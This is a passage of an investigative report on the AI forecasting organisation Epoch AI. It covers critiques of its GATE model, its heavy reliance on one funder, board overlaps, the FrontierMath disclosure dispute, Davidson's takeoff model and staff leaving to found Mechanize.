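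Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *On Not Feeling the AGI* (2025) that the model ignores regulatory, legal and social friction. These are central to what happens if AI does not take off suddenly. Other critics pointed to the time businesses take to adopt new technology and the robots needed for physical work. Potlogea and Ho replied that no single model can include every bottleneck, and that adding more until the results look reasonable risks building the expected answer into the model. That is a fair warning against arbitrary adjustments, but laws and robot costs affect automation even if the results look reasonable without them.

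Some AI researchers think GATE's predictions are too conservative. The model rules out a rapid cycle in which AI improves its own software without much new hardware. It also holds general productivity constant, so AI can't speed up research outside computing. Erdil and colleagues left out the second effect partly because it can make growth tend towards infinity, which their method can't handle. Potlogea and Ho saw the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence in explosive growth. But errors in opposite directions may not cancel out, and nobody has yet measured which are larger.

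Golub was most concerned about the fixed value of ρ. An AI system that now helps experienced workers may later manage or replace them, so the relationship between human and AI work will probably change during the decades the model covers. He also asked for more discussion of new tasks that people might take up. Erdil and colleagues acknowledged both points and left them for later versions. Golub still recommended publication and thought the paper could appear in a leading economics journal.

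### What has happened to GATE since

In January 2026 Epoch AI wrote that further work would involve calibrating GATE with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters to produce realistic predictions. The paper gives the limit on software efficiency as 10,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, and its appendix still contains drafting notes about explanations that need to be added. Besiroglu, who coordinated the project, left for Mechanize within three months of the release, which may have slowed further work.

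No revised version appears to have come out by early December 2026. Epoch said in January that GATE was already helping economists and researchers understand how AI automation might unfold, but gave no example. The paper got some attention outside Epoch, including an episode of an economics podcast, *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*. Epoch's published plans for 2026 did not mention a new version of GATE, but included a separate interactive model that would extend current trends in AI revenue and compute over the next few years.

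## How far did Epoch depend on this funder, and how did the funder use its work?

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96 per cent of the donations that Epoch lists with an amount, but that figure leaves out clients' fees. Its share of everything Epoch said it raised in 2024 was only about 59 per cent, though this depends on which year one large grant belongs to.

### The funder's share of the money

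In November 2026, Epoch AI listed $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving, including the 2022 grant, and $2.2 million from all other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in 2026, and the investor Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in 2025. Schmidt Sciences also paid for a pilot project, but Epoch does not state the amount.

| Measure | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| All donations with a listed amount | 96% |
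| The same, before October 2026 | 93% |
| Money raised in 2025 | 83% |
| Money raised in 2024 | 59% |
| Money raised in 2024 and 2025 together | 73% |

The last three rows compare the grants, as Epoch dates them, with the totals it reported raising from "donors and collaborators". If the $4.1 million grant is dated to 2025, as it is in an online list of Coefficient Giving's grants, the funder's share for 2024 falls to zero and its grants for 2025 exceed everything Epoch said it raised that year. The figure for both years combined, 73 per cent, avoids this problem and is probably the best estimate of the funder's share of total income.

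Even that figure may be too high. The listed donations leave only about $345,000 of the 2025 total for small donors, Schmidt Sciences and 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Even if clients had provided all of it, that would be less than $27,000 per project, but Epoch AI had written a year earlier that its projects typically ranged from $100,000 to $1 million. Epoch may have counted some fees in other years or left them out of the total, or it may have counted only part of the $8.5 million grant in 2025. Each of these would lower the funder's true share, but Epoch doesn't publish its fees, so outsiders can't work out by how much.

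On Epoch's dates, it raised about $2.9 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy in 2024 and spent $3 million. In 2025 it raised about $1.7 million from other sources and spent $5 million. Without Open Philanthropy, Epoch could therefore have covered nearly all its spending in 2024 but only about a third in 2025. Even the 2024 comparison overstates Epoch's independence, because client fees must first pay for the clients' projects, and only the profit can support the free databases.

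A donor's influence also depends on when it pays. Epoch raised far more than it spent in those two years, so it could have kept operating for some time if the funder had disliked its findings and stopped giving. The October 2026 grant should extend that period considerably, unless Coefficient Giving is paying it in instalments that it can stop. Epoch would still need a replacement funder eventually, and no other donor on its list has given even $1 million.

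### Former staff on the board

Tom Davidson joined Open Philanthropy in January 2020 and advised Epoch from its launch. He later became an unpaid officer of the independent Epoch charity. Epoch's tax filing, as published by Civic Intelligence, lists him as vice president and Tamay Besiroglu as president.

By January 2026, the board consisted of Davidson, Ajeya Cotra, Epoch's director Jaime Sevilla and María de la Lama. Epoch AI's page *María de la Lama* lists her as chief operating officer. Two of the four directors were therefore Epoch executives, and the other two had worked for its main funder. Epoch AI's current staff page, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, lists the same four names together.

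Neither Davidson nor Cotra seems to have worked for Coefficient Giving in January 2026. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation, and has also worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to his Forethought biography, *Tom Davidson*. The biography gives no dates for these jobs, so he may still have been working for Open Philanthropy when he became an officer of Epoch.

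Cotra spent more than nine years at the funder and left around December 2025, according to her account in Good Bones' *I'm never satisfied*. She then moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Her move created a different overlap with Epoch, because METR had commissioned a software engineering benchmark from Epoch in 2025.

Epoch does not appear to have published when Cotra joined its board. If she joined before leaving the funder, she was helping to govern an organisation her employer funded. She also contributed to the funder's strategy for AI giving in 2025, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. None of this shows that she took part in decisions about Epoch's grants. A funder's staff can step aside from decisions about organisations they help govern, and small charities benefit from knowledgeable directors. But neither organisation seems to have published how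 it handled any overlap.

Epoch AI wrote in January 2026 that its funding page covered conflicts of interest. The page lists donors, clients and investments in AI shares, but not the two directors' past employment with the largest donor.

### Other donors, clients and FrontierMath

At the end of 2024, Epoch said it wanted new funders who could "diversify our support base". Donations from funders other than Coefficient Giving, counting only those with listed amounts, rose from $80,000 in 2024 to about $1.4 million in 2025. In 2026 they fell to $646,000, while Coefficient Giving gave $26.1 million.

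Some of the new money also came from people close to Open Philanthropy's research. Davidson thanks Carl Shulman for many of the core ideas in his 2023 report on AI progress and Leopold Aschenbrenner for feedback, and both have given to Epoch. More donors like them would make Epoch less vulnerable to one organisation's decision, but they would not necessarily disagree with each other about AI.

Epoch's clients are more varied and include the EU AI Office, the British government, the hedge fund Bridgewater, the energy nonprofit EPRI and several AI companies. Its rules for choosing clients favour projects that it can publish with full editorial control. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors do not subsidise companies. It promises to disclose research sponsorship and does not lobby or recommend policies. It has no limit on how much of its income may come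 from one source.

Relying more on clients would have its own risks, because some of them build the AI systems that Epoch measures. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind paid Epoch to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities.

The risk was clearest with FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI paid for. Epoch told contributing mathematicians about the funding only if they asked. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the problems, and in December 2024 it advertised its o3 model with a reported FrontierMath score of 25 per cent. By January 2025 Epoch faced public criticism for disclosing the funding so late.

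Sevilla accepted much of the criticism. In June 2025 he called the limited disclosure to contributors a mistake and conceded, in Epoch AI's account of its mission, that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' scores. He promised that Epoch would tell all contributors who was paying, name the funders of any benchmark when releasing it, keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access. These changes were substantial but could not undo OpenAI's access to the existing problems. The harder set that Epoch delivered later in 2025 included 20 private holdout problems, which can be used to check whether a model does well only on problems its developer has seen.

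The dispute concerned a client's money, and nobody seems to have accused Open Philanthropy of hiding its role or influencing results. Its general support arguably made Epoch less dependent on companies like OpenAI. So Epoch was choosing between depending on a donor and depending on AI companies, and a donor with no AI product to sell has less reason to care about any one model's score.

### Davidson's model of AI takeoff

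Open Philanthropy used Epoch's work in its own forecasts. Davidson posted a draft of a report for the funder in January 2023, and the final version came out in June as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023).

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. He treated the problem as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable AI. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. The speed is the growth rate of this quantity:

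effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

As in GATE, "software" means the efficiency of the algorithms. If that efficiency doubles in a year while the computing power in the largest run grows fourfold, effective compute grows eightfold.

A simple calculation that left out any help from AI gave a takeoff of about eight years. In Davidson's fuller model, bottlenecks lengthened this to about 12 years, and using AI to automate part of AI research and the wider economy then shortened it to about five. As AI takes over more research tasks in the model, chips and algorithms improve faster, which leads to more capable AI.

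Epoch programmed this model and ran the simulations, as described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. It also built a website where readers could change the assumptions. In one analysis, Epoch ran the model on 10,000 sets of inputs drawn at random from ranges that reflected Davidson's uncertainty. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson's personal estimate had a similar median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model left out sudden breakthroughs and delays in putting AI to use.

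The model's median date for AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 given in Cotra's 2020 report. Davidson had used Cotra's estimates of the compute required, so the difference came from other assumptions, such as higher spending and help from AI.

The "worldview investigations" grant may have paid for some of Epoch's work on the model. Open Philanthropy made the grant in February 2023, between the draft and the final report, and Davidson's question was the kind that "worldview investigations" covered. But Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* names no project or publication, and Epoch does not connect the grant to the model.

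### An unpublished analysis of timelines

Forecasts like Davidson's affect how Open Philanthropy divides its money. On its staff page, it described his research on AI timelines as an input into how much capital AI risk should get compared with other causes.

Coefficient Giving has since worked on a new analysis. Luke Muehlhauser, its managing director for AI governance and policy, said that Epoch's reports had been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for that analysis. He also said that the funder's AI grantmaking depends heavily on timelines. The analysis doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check which estimates it uses or whether they changed any decision.

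Epoch published Muehlhauser's comment in its report on 2025, which included some of the responses to a survey of its users. Epoch had an obvious reason to choose favourable responses, but the comment is still good evidence that the funder used Epoch's numbers, because a senior member of the funder's staff describes a specific use. It is much weaker evidence of how important the numbers were or how they compared with other sources.

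Small differences in such numbers can change a forecast by years. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap in effective compute at a constant growth rate.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 1,000-fold gap | 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, from more computing power alone | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| Eightfold, if algorithms also improve twofold | 3.3 years | 4.4 years |
| 24-fold, if algorithms also improve sixfold | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

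In 2023 Davidson estimated that software improves roughly twofold a year. Epoch's Rosetta Stone paper later estimated that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. A forecaster who accepts the newer estimate would therefore expect either gap to close in about a third less time.

A database of past training runs, such as Epoch's, can't settle the size of the gap, though. At 24-fold annual growth, closing a gap within Davidson's plausible range of ten times to 100 million times would take anywhere from 0.7 to 5.8 years. That uncertainty is larger than the difference between any two growth rates in the table. Growth also may not stay constant, as Davidson's own model shows.

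A funder that relies on research it pays for risks hearing what it already believes. Forecasts of shorter AI timelines can justify a larger AI budget, which can mean more money for Epoch. Epoch's shares in AI and chip companies also give it a financial interest in the industry's growth. Neither incentive proves that its estimates are biased, and much of its data and many of its methods are public, so others can check them. Sevilla has also openly disagreed with views common among AI safety donors. In April 2025 he wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk and, on balance, supported faster AI development. The funder gave Epoch another $26.1 million the following year.

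Open Philanthropy also paid people to challenge its views. In 2023 it ran a contest for arguments that might change its estimates of when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 entries, with first prizes of $50,000. The Forecasting Research Institute received a separate $75,000 for its own research. The contest was a real attempt to find opposing arguments, but it came years before the new timelines analysis. The funder's own worldview research team wound down in the second half of 2025 after members left for other jobs, which may have made outside estimates more important.

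Several forecasts share the same inputs, which is a more likely problem than deliberate bias. The AI Futures Project, which also forecasts AI timelines, used Epoch's capabilities index to estimate software progress for its own model. Epoch has also drawn on the funder's work, since GATE's default estimate of the compute needed for full automation comes from Cotra. If forecasts from these groups agree, it may be because they started from the same numbers.

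### Mechanize

In April 2025, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch to found Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces and tests for training AI, and its stated goal is to automate the whole economy. Some people in the AI safety community objected that money given to reduce AI risk had supported people who now wanted to speed up AI.

This is true in the sense that Open Philanthropy's grants came from its budget for AI risk, and Epoch paid the founders' salaries out of general funds that included those grants. Besiroglu and Erdil also worked on GATE for part of their time at Epoch. But there is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy knew about the company in advance, that Epoch gave the company grant money, or that the founders built its products while working for Epoch.

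The critics also asked whether Mechanize would have to pay for any benchmarks developed at Epoch. Sevilla replied in June that if former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there, Epoch "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". He did not say whether it had made such a deal with Mechanize.

Sevilla argued that Epoch had always employed people with different beliefs about AI. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and accepts projects that may speed up that progress if their main purpose is to inform the public.

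Epoch raised money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, and by then its director had become less worried about AI risk. Donors who had supported Epoch because they thought its leaders shared their concerns might reasonably have wanted to know this. Open Philanthropy would have had less reason to complain, because its published grant descriptions mention research and forecasting and include no requirement that Epoch hold any particular view.

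Epoch's research might also speed up AI even if no one leaves Epoch to start a company. A donor who gave Epoch what he called a "token amount" through Manifund, a funding platform, worried that its work could persuade more people to join a race to build AI. He thought the effect was probably small, since most people already knew that AI was important and the leading companies had better information than Epoch. His reasoning is plausible for the leading companies, but Epoch's intended readers include investors and governments, which know less.

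Open Philanthropy made its $8.5 million grant to Epoch in the same month that Mechanize was announced, and may have approved the money before learning of the company. It certainly knew by 2026, when it made three more grants to Epoch, but it has not publicly explained how it weighed the criticism.
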